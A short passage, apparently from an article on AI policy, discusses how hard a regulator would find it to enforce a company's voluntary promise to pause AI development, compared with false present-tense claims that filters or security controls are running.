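It would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. That would be difficult with a promise to pause in the future, especially in a policy that Anthropic calls voluntary and "a living document". Claims about the present are riskier. If a company tells business customers that filters or security controls are running when they aren't, a regulator can compare the claim with the company's records, and the customers may well have relied on it when they chose the product.
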